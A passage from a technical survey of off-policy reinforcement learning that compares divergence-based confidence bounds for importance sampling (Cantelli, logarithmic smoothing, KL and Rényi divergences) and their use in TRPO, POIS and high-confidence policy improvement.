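For the values in the table above, this gives 0.30 at δ = 0.05 and 0.45 at δ = 0.001. The 2021 paper has a slightly smaller constant for s = −1, so its margin equals the one for clipping. The advantage of power-mean weights is therefore their gradient, which is never zero for a positive weight and is at most 1/(4λ) times the gradient of the log-probability. The gradient is still small for extreme weights. In the three-outcome example, where λ is 0.071, the weight of 1,310 becomes 13.9, and its gradient is about 0.14 times that of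 the log-probability.

The method also works when d_2 is infinite, provided E_Q[w^α] is finite for some α between 1 and 2. The margin then shrinks in proportion to N^(−(α−1)/α). For example, a Gaussian target policy 1.5 times as wide as the behaviour policy has an infinite d_2 but a finite E_Q[w^1.5]. With α = 1.5, halving the margin takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when d_2 is finite.

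When d_2 has no closed form, an algorithm can estimate it from the corrected weights, which are better behaved than the original ones, and adjust λ until λ and the estimate are consistent. The guarantee is then considerably weaker. It holds with probability 1 − 4δ, doubles the constant and requires a finite third moment. With the recommended settings, the required sample size also grows as the seventh power of d_2.

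The main simulation estimates the mean of 100 cos(2πy) when y has mean 0.5 and variance 1.9, using samples from a standard normal distribution. This makes d_2 about 27.9. With 1,000 samples, the average absolute errors over 60 runs were:

| Estimator | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain | 5.84 |
| Self-normalised | 5.14 |
| Clipped | 4.22 |
| Power mean, λ from the exact d_2 | 3.52 |
| Power mean, λ from the data | 2.06 |

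The last result is less impressive than it looks because this test favors estimators that pull all the weights towards 1. The mean of the cosine is almost 0 under both distributions, so averaging the samples without weights would give an average error of about 1.8, lower than any value in the table. The guarantee for the data-driven version also does not apply here, because the third moment is infinite once the target variance exceeds 1.5.

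Other experiments used contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where an agent sees some information, picks an action and receives a reward. Across 110 conditions, the power-mean estimator with the exact d_2 performed about as well as self-normalisation. Its benefit was clearer in avoiding large errors. In 5,000 repetitions with 30 samples each and rewards of 0 or 1, the plain estimate was wrong by more than 5 in 2% of cases, while the power-mean estimate never had an error that large. When the estimators were used as learning objectives, power-mean weights gave the best policies on two datasets and self-normalisation did on the other two.

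### Bounds without a divergence

All the margins since Cantelli's contain d_2. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, derived a bound for contextual bandits that does not. For rewards between 0 and 1, the form given in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a thesis that builds on this work, is

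V_λ = (1/(λN)) Σ ln(1 + λ w_i R_i).

The logarithm hardly changes small weighted rewards but strongly reduces large ones. A weighted reward of 1,000 counts as 46 when λ is 0.1.

A short argument gives the bound. Let X_i = w_i R_i, so that the mean of 1 + λX_i is 1 + λJ. The product of the N independent ratios (1 + λX_i)/(1 + λJ) then has mean 1. It is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

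**J ≥ (exp(λV_λ − ln(1/δ)/N) − 1)/λ ≥ V_λ − ln(1/δ)/(λN)**.

This bound holds for any λ > 0 fixed in advance, and every quantity in it is known or observed. It requires neither bounded weights nor finite variance. The proof assumes only that the weighted rewards are independent and non-negative, so it also applies to whole trajectories with non-negative returns, although Sakhi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

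The divergence reappears in the question of how far the bound falls below the true value. The smoothed estimate is too low on average by at most λS_λ, where

S_λ = E_Q[(wR)²/(1 + λwR)].

S_λ is never more than the second moment of the weighted reward, which is at most d_2. It can be much smaller than d_2 if heavily weighted actions rarely earn a reward, and it stays finite even when d_2 is infinite. With the best λ, the estimate's error is at most 2√(E_Q[w²R²] ln(2/δ)/N) with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy far from the data can still have a valid lower bound, but the bound will usually be too low to be useful.

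On a chess endgame dataset, Sakhi and colleagues measured the gap between each bound and the true value, as a percentage of the true value. With 16,384 samples, the gap was 3.5% for logarithmic smoothing, 13.8% for an empirical Bernstein bound on clipped weights and 25.7% for a bound on the self-normalised estimator. They also used the bound to choose among four policies in 110 scenarios, and never chose one worse than the behaviour policy. When they chose by the plain or self-normalised estimate, they sometimes did.

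The user still has to choose λ. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) removes this choice by treating the problem as a series of bets. To test whether J could be as low as v, a gambler starts with wealth 1 and stakes a fraction b of their current wealth on each sample. Each sample multiplies the stake by X_i/v, and the gambler keeps the rest as cash. If J equals v, the game is fair, and the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest v at which the wealth stays below 1/δ.

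Logarithmic smoothing is equivalent to betting a fixed fraction, λv/(1 + λv), of current wealth each round. Ryu and colleagues instead divide the starting money among all possible fractions, using a method from portfolio theory. Their final wealth is within a factor of √(π(N+1)) of the wealth that the best fixed fraction would have produced. The gap between their bound and the true value depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, while Sakhi and colleagues' guarantee depends on the raw second moment.

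This matters most when the weighted rewards hardly vary. If all 1,000 of them equal 1, the 95% lower bound is about 0.90 with logarithmic smoothing at λ = 1/√N and 0.99 with betting. In the two-action example, where they vary a great deal, fixing λ works better. The samples needed to show that the target policy beats 0.53 with 95% confidence, if the data match their expected frequencies, are roughly:

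| Bound | Samples |
|---|---|
| Clipped weights, 2 + √3 version | 3,900 |
| Cantelli | 2,700 |
| Hoeffding | 2,100 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 1,300 |
| Ryu and colleagues | 1,000 |
| Cantelli, after subtracting the midpoint | 670 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 1/√N | 510 |

The clipped bound comes last because it has a larger constant and clipping brings no benefit at this confidence level. The threshold would be over 100, and no weight here exceeds 9.

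When Sakhi and colleagues use logarithmic smoothing for learning, a divergence again appears explicitly in the bound. Their learned policy draws its parameters from a probability distribution, and the bound has to hold for all such distributions at once, so it includes an extra term, the KL divergence between the learned distribution and a reference distribution fixed in advance, divided by λN. The reference is usually the one that generates the behaviour policy, so the term penalises moving away from it. Over 200 scenarios, minimising this bound guaranteed on average 26% of the largest possible improvement over the behaviour policy, and the learned policies achieved 37%.

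*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to data that arrive in successive batches, because the original bound does not allow retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives. It also notes that the term corresponding to S_λ does not vanish even if the behaviour policy is already optimal.

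## Why the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not enough

Many policy-learning algorithms limit the KL divergence between the old and new policies instead of D_2. Both are built from the importance weights of the target policy's own samples:

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ln w], while D_2(P‖Q) = ln E_P[w].

The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, so a weight of 10,000 enters the average as only 9.2. It never exceeds D_2, but it can be small even when D_2 is infinite.

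*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng et al., 2026) uses this inequality to justify giving old data less priority in training. The inequality implies that the effective sample size of N old samples is at most N exp(−KL). A large KL divergence therefore guarantees that the effective sample size is a small fraction of N, but that fraction can also be small when the KL divergence is small.

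### Two pairs of distributions that look close

Suppose some rare action has probability 0.01 under the target policy and 0.000001 under the behaviour policy. Its weight is 10,000, and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. Then

KL = 0.01 × ln 10,000 + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.08,

d_2 = 0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99² ≈ 101.

Judging by the KL divergence alone, 1,000 samples could be worth as many as 921 direct ones. They are actually worth about 10.

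Suppose every return is 1. In 99.9% of batches of 1,000, the rare action never appears and the estimate is 0.99. In nearly all the others, it appears once and the estimate is 10.99. If we replace d_2 in Cantelli's bound with exp(KL), which is 1.09, and set δ = 0.0005, the margin is about 1.5. A batch containing the rare action then gives a lower bound of about 9.5, although the true return is 1. Such batches occur at twice the allowed failure rate δ. With the correct d_2, the margin is 14.2 and the bound holds.

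More data can compensate for a d_2 of 101, but not for an infinite one. If the behaviour policy draws its action from N(0, 1) and the target policy from N(0, 2.25), the KL divergence is only ½(2.25 − 1 − ln 2.25), or about 0.22. But d_2 is infinite because the target's variance is more than twice the behaviour policy's. A draw at least five standard deviations from the mean has a weight of at least 690 and occurs about once in 1.7 million samples. More extreme draws are rarer, but their weights grow so fast that the sample mean of w² never converges.

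### What the KL divergence does in trust-region methods

Trust-region methods improve a policy in small steps and collect new data after each one. The best known is TRPO, introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). Its limit on the KL divergence addresses a different problem from sampling error.

The theory uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much the expected return rises if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The gain from switching policies is exactly

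J − J_Q = 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s, a)],

where J_Q is the old policy's expected return, and the average is over states and actions of the new policy, with later steps discounted. The new policy hasn't run yet, so the algorithm doesn't know which states it will visit. It therefore maximises a surrogate objective L, which uses the old policy's states instead:

L = J_Q + 1/(1−γ) · E_Q[(π_P(a|s)/π_Q(a|s)) · A(s, a)].

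*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a first-order approximation because its value and gradient are correct when the two policies are equal. The approximation gets worse as the new policy reaches different states.

TRPO's proof limits this error by linking the two policies' random choices so that they pick the same action as often as possible. Let β be the largest total variation distance between their action distributions in any state, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. The linked policies pick the same action with probability at least 1 − β at each step, and they visit the same states until their actions first differ. The probability that their actions have matched for t steps is therefore at least (1 − β)^t. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state, so the new policy's is at most proportional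 to β. The probability that their actions have differed by a given step is also roughly proportional to β, so the bound on the surrogate's error is proportional to β².

Since β² is at most the largest KL divergence in any state, the final result is

J ≥ L − C · max_s KL(π_Q(·|s) ‖ π_P(·|s)), with C = 4γε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage. At γ = 0.99, C is about 40,000ε, so a KL divergence of just 0.01 costs 400 times the largest advantage. The practical algorithm replaces this penalty with a constraint, which allows larger steps. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that total variation is the distance that arises naturally in the argument, and keeps the bound in that form.

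Every quantity in this bound is exact. Neither the number of trajectories nor δ appears in it, and the penalty is zero when the two policies are identical, regardless of batch size. Metelli and colleagues (2018) note that the KL term therefore doesn't really account for the uncertainty that importance sampling adds.

TRPO's divergence also runs in the opposite direction from D_2(P‖Q), with the old policy first. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), TRPO's guarantee holds in either direction, because total variation is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality bounds it both ways. But the direction matters a great deal for sampling error. Suppose the behaviour policy Q never picks action B and the target policy P picks it 1% of the time. TRPO's divergence, KL(Q‖P), is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, even though the data contain no information about B, while KL(P‖Q) and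 D_2(P‖Q) are infinite.

In practice, the constraint limits the average KL divergence over states that the old policy visited, rather than the maximum over all states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) proves that a performance guarantee still holds with this change. But a state that makes up one in a thousand of the old policy's visits can have a KL divergence of 10 and add only 0.01 to the average. If the new policy visits that state often, its trajectories can have very large importance weights.

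A KL constraint suits TRPO because the surrogate objective weights single actions rather than whole trajectories, so its sampling variance doesn't grow exponentially with the horizon as a trajectory weight's does. The surrogate's main error comes from using states visited by the old policy instead of the new one, and the KL term bounds this error. A high-confidence bound based on trajectory weights uses an unbiased estimate, so it requires a limit on the variance instead.

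### Adding up over a trajectory

The per-step KL divergences, averaged over the target policy's states, add up to the KL divergence between trajectories. D_2 generally doesn't follow this rule, because it takes the logarithm after averaging.

The two-step example from earlier, in which the policies disagree in state X and agree in state Y, shows what happens if we apply the KL rule to D_2 anyway:

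| Environment | KL, by the sum rule (exact) | D_2, by the same rule (wrong) | True D_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B leads to X | 3.34 | 3.98 | 4.19 |
| B leads to Y | 1.93 | 2.30 | 2.10 |

The errors are modest here, but one of them is in the unsafe direction.

When the per-state divergence is constant, both the KL divergence and D_2 grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a small divergence per step can become a large one over a trajectory. Suppose the two policies choose Gaussian actions with the same standard deviation, and the KL divergence is 0.01 at every step, which corresponds to a shift in the mean of 0.14 standard deviations. D_2 is then exactly twice the KL divergence, or 0.02 per step and 20 over 1,000 steps. The exponentiated divergence is e^20, or about 490 million, so 1,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of about 0.000002. Keeping D_2 at 1 over the whole trajectory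 would require a per-step KL divergence of 0.0005. Because a fixed per-step limit doesn't account for the horizon, the same limit can be cautious in a short task but fail to control the trajectory weights in a long one.

### When a limit on the KL divergence is enough

For small policy changes, D_2 is about twice the KL divergence, so the two constraints are nearly equivalent. With one-dimensional Gaussian policies, a TRPO-style KL limit of 0.01 in a given state allows the standard deviation to grow by at most about 11%. D_2 in that state is then at most about 0.027, compared with the 0.02 obtained by doubling the KL divergence. Such a limit rules out the infinite d_2 of the earlier Gaussian example, provided it applies in every state and not only on average.

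A cap on the weights also makes the KL divergence informative. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, prove that if no weight exceeds M, then

d_2(P‖Q) ≤ 1 + c(M) · KL(P‖Q), with c(M) = (M − 1)² / (M ln M − M + 1).

We can compare the two divergences one sample at a time. The χ² divergence is the mean of (w − 1)² under Q. The KL divergence is the mean of w ln w − w + 1 under Q, because −w + 1 has mean zero. The ratio of the first function to the second increases with w, so it is at most its value at w = M.

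| Largest weight M | c(M) |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 27 |
| 10,000 | 1,218 |

No smaller constant works for all pairs of distributions with the same cap. In the rare-action example, where M is 10,000, the formula gives a ceiling of 101, which matches the true d_2. An older inequality, which Sason and Verdú improve on, has 2M in place of c(M) and would give about 1,600. As M approaches 1, c(M) approaches 2, which agrees with the small-step rule.

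Over a trajectory, however, the caps on the action ratios multiply. If each ratio can be as large as 1.2, the weight after 100 steps can reach 83 million, and c(M) is about 4.8 million. The KL divergence would have to be tiny for the formula to give a useful limit.

A clear practical advantage of KL(Q‖P) is that we can estimate it directly from the behaviour policy's data as the average of −ln w. For Gaussian policies with a shift of 0.5 over 100 steps, its true value is 12.5, and 100 trajectories estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. As we saw earlier, the mean squared weight from such a batch is typically wrong by a factor of trillions. The KL divergence is therefore a good warning that policies have moved apart, but a low value does not prove that the weights are well behaved.

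### Typical errors and rare ones

There is also a sense in which the KL divergence gives the right sample size and the variance asks for too much. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure the error by its average absolute size instead of its average square. They prove that with N = exp(KL + t) samples, for any t ≥ 0,

E|estimate − J| ≤ ‖f‖_{P,2} · [e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_P(ln w > KL + t/2)],

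where ‖f‖_{P,2} is the square root of the mean squared return under the target policy.

The two terms correspond to weights below and above a threshold of M = exp(KL + t/2). Below the threshold, the variance is at most M/N = e^(−t/2) times the mean squared return, and taking the square root gives the first term. The second term covers the samples above the threshold and is small if the target policy rarely produces such large weights.

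Chatterjee and Diaconis derive a lower limit on the sample size from the case where every trajectory has a return of 1. With only exp(KL − t) samples, the estimate is very likely to fall well short of 1, unless ln w is often far below its mean under the target policy. So when the spread of ln w is small compared with the KL divergence, roughly exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient.

One of their examples amounts to a series of independent choices between two actions. Suppose there are 100 choices, the behaviour policy picks both actions equally often, and the target policy picks the first with probability 0.7. The KL divergence is 8.2, so exp(KL) is about 3,700, while d_2 is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. Choosing the sample size from the variance would therefore require hundreds of times more data than choosing it from the KL divergence.

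But exp(KL) is only a rough guide to the required sample size. The standard deviation of ln w in this example is 3.9, and one standard deviation changes the sample size by a factor of about 50. In the 1,000-step Gaussian example, the KL divergence is 10 and exp(KL) is 22,000. Half of the target policy's trajectories have weights above 22,000, but 92% of batches of 22,000 samples contain no such trajectory. If every return is 1, the estimates from those batches average 0.5 instead of 1. Covering 98% of the target policy's trajectories would take about 170 million samples, which is not far below the d_2 of 490 million. The gap between these two sample sizes becomes large only when the KL divergence is much bigger, and neither is practical then.

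*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact for estimates of an event's probability. Along a sequence of problems, each with its own sample size N, the ratio of the estimate to the true value converges to 1 if and only if w/N tends to zero, where w is the weight of a sample drawn from the target distribution conditioned on the event. If the fluctuations of ln w are unbounded, ln N must exceed the KL divergence by much more than their typical size.

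The two criteria don't contradict each other, because one describes typical errors and the other gives heavy weight to rare large ones. In the rare-action example with 1,000 samples and every return equal to 1, the estimate is nearly always off by 0.01, but about once in a thousand batches it is off by 10. The average absolute error is 0.02, but the standard deviation is 0.32 because squaring makes the rare error count a million times as much as a typical one.

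Beh and colleagues give a more extreme case. To estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a high threshold, a popular method samples from the normal distribution closest in KL divergence to the standard normal restricted to values above the threshold. As the threshold rises, this KL divergence approaches 0.42, and the relative error vanishes as long as the sample size also grows, however slowly. But the importance weights w become badly behaved, and at a threshold of 4 the mean of w^α is finite only for α below about 1.05. Beh and colleagues call this puzzling, and conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once there are enough samples for it to work too.

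Rare errors matter for a safety guarantee when their probability exceeds δ, and a user who knows only the KL divergence can't tell whether it does. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) notes that a conservative user of importance sampling might prefer to minimise the variance.

The problem may not be detectable from the data either. Chatterjee and Diaconis simulated the example with 100 choices and found that the standard deviation computed from the samples stayed fairly small even when the actual error was not. They expect estimates of the KL divergence from the same weights to have similar problems. They suggest checking that the largest weight's share of the total weight is small on average. This check performed much better in that simulation, but they also construct a case where it fails, in which one rare outcome has a huge weight and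 all the others have equal weights. Our rare-action example is such a case, since a batch without the rare action gives a share of 0.001, which looks ideal.

### Choosing the order

The orders between 1 and 2 offer a compromise, and clipping shows what each one is worth. Suppose we clip the weights at M. For α between 1 and 2, the square of a clipped weight is at most M^(2−α) w^α, which limits the variance, and the amount removed by clipping is at most w^α/M^(α−1), which limits the bias. Choosing M to balance the two gives

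root mean squared error ≤ √2 · ‖f‖∞ · (d_α(P‖Q)/N)^((α−1)/α).

At α = 2 the exponent is 1/2, the usual square-root rate. As α approaches 1 the exponent approaches zero, and the bound stops shrinking as N grows. With 1,000 samples and returns between −1 and 1, the two examples from the start of this section give:

| Order α | Rare action: d_α | Error at most | Wide Gaussian: d_α | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
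| 1 (KL) | 1.09 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 1.25 | 1.40 | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 3.94 | 0.22 | 1.78 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 101 | 0.45 | Infinite | None |

Order 1.5 gives a useful limit for the wide Gaussian, where order 2 gives none. It is also better for the rare action at this sample size, although order 2 is better once there are a few tens of thousands of samples. Using order 1.5 requires an estimator that clips or otherwise shrinks its weights, because the plain estimator has infinite variance whenever d_2 is infinite.

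A finite KL divergence still places a weak limit on the probability of large weights. Under the target policy, the probability of a weight above N is at most (KL + 1)/ln N, by an argument that Beh and colleagues use. For the rare action and N = 1,000, this bound is 16%. Halving the bound would take a million samples, and halving it again would take a trillion.

Order 2 is the lowest order that gives the square-root rate. Higher orders can't improve on that rate in general, because even an average of direct samples from the target policy converges no faster. They control very rare errors more tightly, but exclude more policies. Order 2 also works directly with Cantelli's inequality, without clipping.

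Constraining the Rényi divergence of order ∞ limits the largest weight, so a Gaussian policy cannot become wider, and its mean cannot shift unless the policy also becomes narrower. Shifting the mean by a hundredth of a standard deviation at constant width raises d_2 only to 1.0001 but makes the largest weight infinite.

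## Using the divergence as a constraint during learning

A learning algorithm can keep a new policy close to its data by subtracting a penalty that grows with d_2 from the estimated return, or by limiting d_2 at every update. It can also search without these restrictions and accept the resulting policy only if a lower bound on its return is high enough. The lower bounds derived so far assume that the policy was chosen without looking at the data, which is a serious problem for an algorithm that chooses its policy by maximising one of them.

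### A penalty on the estimated return

Policy optimisation via importance sampling (POIS), which Metelli and colleagues introduced in 2018, maximises the lower bound from Cantelli's inequality:

L(P) = (1/N) Σ w_i R_i − λ √(d_2(P‖Q)/N), where λ = ‖f‖∞ √((1−δ)/δ).

The user controls the weight of the penalty through δ. A smaller δ demands more confidence and makes the penalty heavier.

POIS runs the current policy to collect a batch of trajectories, then takes a series of gradient steps that increase L on that batch. During these steps, the policy that produced the batch remains the behaviour policy, while the target policy moves away from it. The steps end when L stops improving or after a fixed number (10 or 20 in the experiments). The target policy then becomes the current policy, and POIS collects a fresh batch with it. POIS makes more use of each batch than simpler methods such as REINFORCE,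 which take one gradient step and then discard the batch.

The penalty doesn't change the first step from REINFORCE's, because d_2 has its minimum at P = Q and its gradient there is zero. The penalty then grows slowly at first, and very fast as the policies move further apart. For Gaussian policies with 100 trajectories, returns between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.12 when the policies are identical, 0.20 when they are one standard deviation apart over the whole trajectory, 0.90 at two, and 11 at three.

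Each gradient step also needs a length. POIS assumes that L, followed along the gradient direction, is shaped like a parabola. Let u be the gain that the slope predicts for a trial step, and y the gain that the step actually produces. The top of the parabola is then at the step whose predicted gain is

u² / (2(u − y)).

If the slope predicts a gain of 1 and the trial step gains only 0.2, the next trial step is 0.625 times as long. If the gain is close to or above the prediction, POIS lengthens the step by a fixed factor. It repeats this until the improvement is negligible, up to a maximum of 30 times.

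When POIS searches over ordinary policies, P and Q are distributions over trajectories and d_2 depends on the environment, so the algorithm estimates d_2 with the per-step product. In a 2020 paper, Metelli and colleagues added a version that uses per-decision weights and a penalty that combines the divergences of the trajectory prefixes.

### Searching over hyperpolicies

Another version of POIS avoids estimating d_2 by moving the randomness from the actions to the policy's parameters. A hyperpolicy is a probability distribution over those parameters, usually a normal distribution with a separate mean and standard deviation for each one. Learning adjusts these means and standard deviations. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a parameter vector θ from the hyperpolicy and follows the policy with those parameters until the episode ends. The policy is normally deterministic.

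If ν is the hyperpolicy, the probability of drawing θ and then producing the trajectory τ is ν(θ)p(τ|θ). The second factor is the same under the old and new hyperpolicies, so it cancels:

w = ν_P(θ)p(τ|θ) / (ν_Q(θ)p(τ|θ)) = ν_P(θ)/ν_Q(θ).

The weight is a ratio of two normal densities, and the closed form gives d_2 exactly, whatever the environment and however long the episode.

d_2 now grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as it did before with the horizon. If each of n means shifts by m standard deviations, d_2 is exp(nm²). A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each mean gives a d_2 of 1.1 for a simple controller with ten parameters and about 22,000 for a neural network with 1,000 parameters.

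To train networks this way, Metelli and colleagues replaced d_2/N with the estimate based on self-normalised weights and divided the parameters into one block per neuron, each with its own weights and penalty. A block has about 100 parameters, so a shift of 0.1 in each gives a d_2 of only 2.7. In a short test on cart-pole, training solved the task only with both changes.

Only part of the reduction in the penalty is real, because each block's objective estimates the effect of changing that block while all the others keep their old distributions. POIS changes every block before it collects new data, and the divergence between the complete hyperpolicies is still about 22,000. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that separate optimisation ignores interactions between the blocks.

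### A hard limit on the variance of the weights

An algorithm can also fix how much variance it will tolerate and find the best policy change within that limit. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the expected return rises by about gᵀΔ, where g is its gradient. The variance of the weights is about ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Metelli and colleagues therefore consider the problem

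maximise gᵀΔ subject to ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ε².

The solution uses the whole allowance, since a longer step in the same direction would otherwise gain more. At the best point on the boundary, g must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, which is 2FΔ, because otherwise a small move along the boundary would increase the gain. This means that Δ = cF⁻¹g for some positive number c. Substituting this into ΔᵀFΔ = ε² gives c²gᵀF⁻¹g = ε², and so

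**Δ = ε F⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g)**.

The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. Compared with the ordinary gradient, it gives less weight to parameters that strongly affect the agent's behaviour. TRPO's update has the same form, because the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ for a small parameter change Δ.

For the two-action policy, the formula gives a step of ε√(q(1−q)) in the probability q of choosing B. With ε = 0.5, q can rise from 0.1 to 0.25, or from 0.5 to 0.75. The variance of the weights is exactly 0.25 in both cases, so 1,000 samples have an effective sample size of 800.

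For a Gaussian policy, the limit holds only approximately. F is 1/σ² for the mean and 2 for the logarithm of σ, so a step that changes only the mean shifts it by εσ, while a step that only widens the policy multiplies σ by exp(ε/√2). The actual variances are:

| ε | Intended variance, ε² | Step in the mean only | Step in the width only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
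| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Infinite |

When ε exceeds 0.49, a step that only widens the policy increases its standard deviation to more than √2 times the old value, where d_2 is infinite. If d_2 has a closed form, an algorithm can guard against this by computing d_2 exactly after each step and shortening the step if necessary.

The formula also gives the same amount of variance to every update, however small or noisy the gradient is. An algorithm that uses it has to reduce ε over time, or it will keep changing the policy after reaching a good one.

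In their experiments, Metelli and colleagues used the natural gradient only for hyperpolicies, where F is diagonal and known exactly. With ordinary policies, they would have had to estimate F from weighted trajectories, and these estimates become very unreliable as the target policy moves away from the policy that collected the trajectories. Even for hyperpolicies, they used the natural gradient only for the direction of each step and chose its length by line search on L.

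### A test before deployment

The 2015 algorithm *High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses a fifth of the data to search for one candidate policy and the rest to test it. It doesn't explicitly limit the divergence, but a policy far from the data tends to fail the test because the lower bound on its performance is too low.

Thomas and colleagues designed the search to find policies likely to pass the test. For each candidate policy, the algorithm uses the training trajectories to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest self-normalised estimate. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

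With few trajectories, this search overfits and tends to find a candidate that looks certain to pass but fails. A second version therefore considers only mixtures, which choose each action from the new policy with probability κ and from the initial policy otherwise. It sets κ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on one part of the training data and checking on another. If the initial policy also produced the data, mixing limits the divergence because it changes an action ratio of r to 1 + κ(r − 1), which multiplies the variance of a single step's weights by κ². In the two-action example, κ = 0.5 reduces the variance from 7.11 to 1.78.

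Thomas and colleagues offer three lower bounds for the test. Their bound on truncated returns guarantees the stated error rate. The other two are based on Student's t-test, which assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, and the bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of that average by resampling the data. They call an algorithm that relies on either of these two "semi-safe".

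Thomas and colleagues compared the bounds on samples from a skewed distribution chosen to resemble weighted returns, using 20 to 2,000 samples, 100,000 trials and an allowed error rate of δ = 0.05. The guaranteed bound never failed, so it was much more cautious than necessary. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the number of samples increased, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5%. These results come from a single distribution, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the t-test and bootstrap can both exceed the allowed error rate on others.

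The algorithm can run again whenever more data arrive, but each run brings another chance of error. The original paper bounded the total error probability over k runs by 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. After 20 runs at δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Keeping the total over 20 runs to at most 5% would require δ = 0.0025 in each run. This widens a margin based on √ln(1/δ) by 41%, but it makes Cantelli's margin 4.6 times as wide.

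### Whether the bound survives optimisation

POIS computes a lower bound and maximises it on the same data, with no separate test. The bound can then fail far more often than δ allows.

Suppose a hyperpolicy draws 200 parameters from normal distributions with standard deviation 1, and the return is randomly 1 or −1 regardless of the parameters. Every hyperpolicy has an expected return of 0. In a batch of 10,000 trajectories, however, each parameter has a chance correlation of about 0.01 with the return. An optimiser can exploit all 200 correlations by shifting the means in the direction of these correlations. The combined correlation along that direction is about 0.01 × √200 = 0.14.

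If the optimiser shifts the hyperpolicy by one standard deviation in the direction where the noise is most favourable, the importance sampling estimate is about 0.14. Since d_2 is e, Cantelli's margin at δ = 0.05 is 4.36 × √(e/10,000), or 0.07. The supposed 95% lower bound is therefore about 0.07, although the true value is 0. This happens in practically every batch, because the penalty accounts for the noise in one policy's estimate but not for the optimiser's choice of that direction. On a new batch, the same hyperpolicy would have an estimate near 0 and a lower bound near −0.07.

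Held-out data solve the problem because the search finishes before the algorithm uses the test set, so the candidate policy is fixed in advance with respect to those data. Testing on four fifths of the trajectories instead of all of them widens the margin by only 12%. The larger drawbacks are that the search can use only the remaining fifth and that the user gets no new policy if the candidate fails. Testing a second candidate on the same data would bring back the original problem.

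The next batch that POIS collects is also independent of the search, and it shows how good the new policy is because it comes directly from that policy. However, the agent has to run the policy to collect it. This does no harm in a simulator, but a bad treatment rule could harm patients before the data showed that it was bad.

**A uniform bound** holds for every policy in a class at the same time, so it also holds for whichever policy the search selects. For a class of M policies, we can get one by computing each policy's bound with δ/M instead of δ. The probability that any of the M bounds fails is then at most δ. The cost depends heavily on the type of bound. At δ = 0.05, the margins grow by these factors:

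| Number of policies | Cantelli | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1.8 |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 2.9 |

Because POIS uses Cantelli's inequality rather than clipping, its bound becomes useless when it has to cover a large class.

**Discretisation** makes a continuous policy class finite by restricting the search to a grid. With ten parameters and ten possible values for each, the grid contains 10 billion policies. With clipped weights, a bound can hold for all of them at once with a margin only 2.9 times as wide as for a single policy, but finding the best policy would mean evaluating every one. If the return changes only gradually with the parameters, a bound that holds on a fine enough grid also holds for the policies between grid points, with a small correction.

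Cortes and colleagues proved a uniform bound for importance weighting in supervised learning, with a term that grows with the complexity of the predictor class. In their setting, P and Q stay fixed while the predictor varies. In policy learning, each candidate policy has its own P and so its own weights, which means a uniform bound also requires a limit on d_2 across the class.

### Conservative exploration

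Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used a uniform bound for an agent that learns while it is in use. The agent has a baseline policy with a known expected return J_b. After every episode k, the expected returns of the policies it has run so far must satisfy

J_1 + … + J_k ≥ (1 − η) k J_b,

where η is the fraction of the baseline's return that the user is prepared to lose.

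In each episode, the algorithm, called COPTIMIST, first picks the policy with the highest upper bound on its return, because a policy with an uncertain value may turn out to be excellent. It then adds the lower bounds for this policy and all earlier ones. If the total satisfies the condition, it runs the new policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. When J_b is unknown, it uses an upper bound on J_b instead.

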